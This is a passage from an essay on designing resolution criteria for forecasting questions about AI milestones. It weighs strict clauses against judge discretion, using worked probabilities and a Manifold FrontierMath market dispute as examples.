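A clause is worth adding only if it prevents more misleading answers than it causes. Suppose a clause would lower the chance of a YES by ten percentage points if the target has not arrived, and by five if it has. If the target has a 30% chance of arriving, the clause prevents a misleading YES 7% of the time (0.70 × 0.10) and causes a misleading NO 1.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.05), so it is worth including. If the target has a 90% chance of arriving, the same clause prevents a misleading YES 1% of the time and causes a misleading NO 4.5%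 of the time, so the author should leave it out. Strict conditions therefore suit milestones that still look unlikely, and an author who reuses an old question after AI has nearly reached its target should probably loosen them.

Replacing some of a question's clauses with a judge's discretion keeps the text short, but forecasters then have to predict what the judge will decide. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, traders spent more effort on whether AI Digest would accept OpenAI's own score of 32% than on mathematics. One trader put that score at more than double Epoch AI's figure. A related market had already resolved based on the 32%, and a trader who thought the score should count admitted that the market might have to be "unresolved" if AI Digest disagreed. One trader eventually looked for Lifland's comments on another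 site.

The discussion under *Systematizing Epistemics* presents this as a choice between writing the details beforehand and stating principles with a procedure for applying them later. Detailed rules are better for a benchmark score due within a year, because the author can foresee most of the ways to reach it and forecasters can check the text for themselves. They are a poor choice for a milestone ten years away, where a sentence describing the target, a few sample rulings and a panel that has agreed to serve will probably hold up better than 230 words about time limits and Lean.
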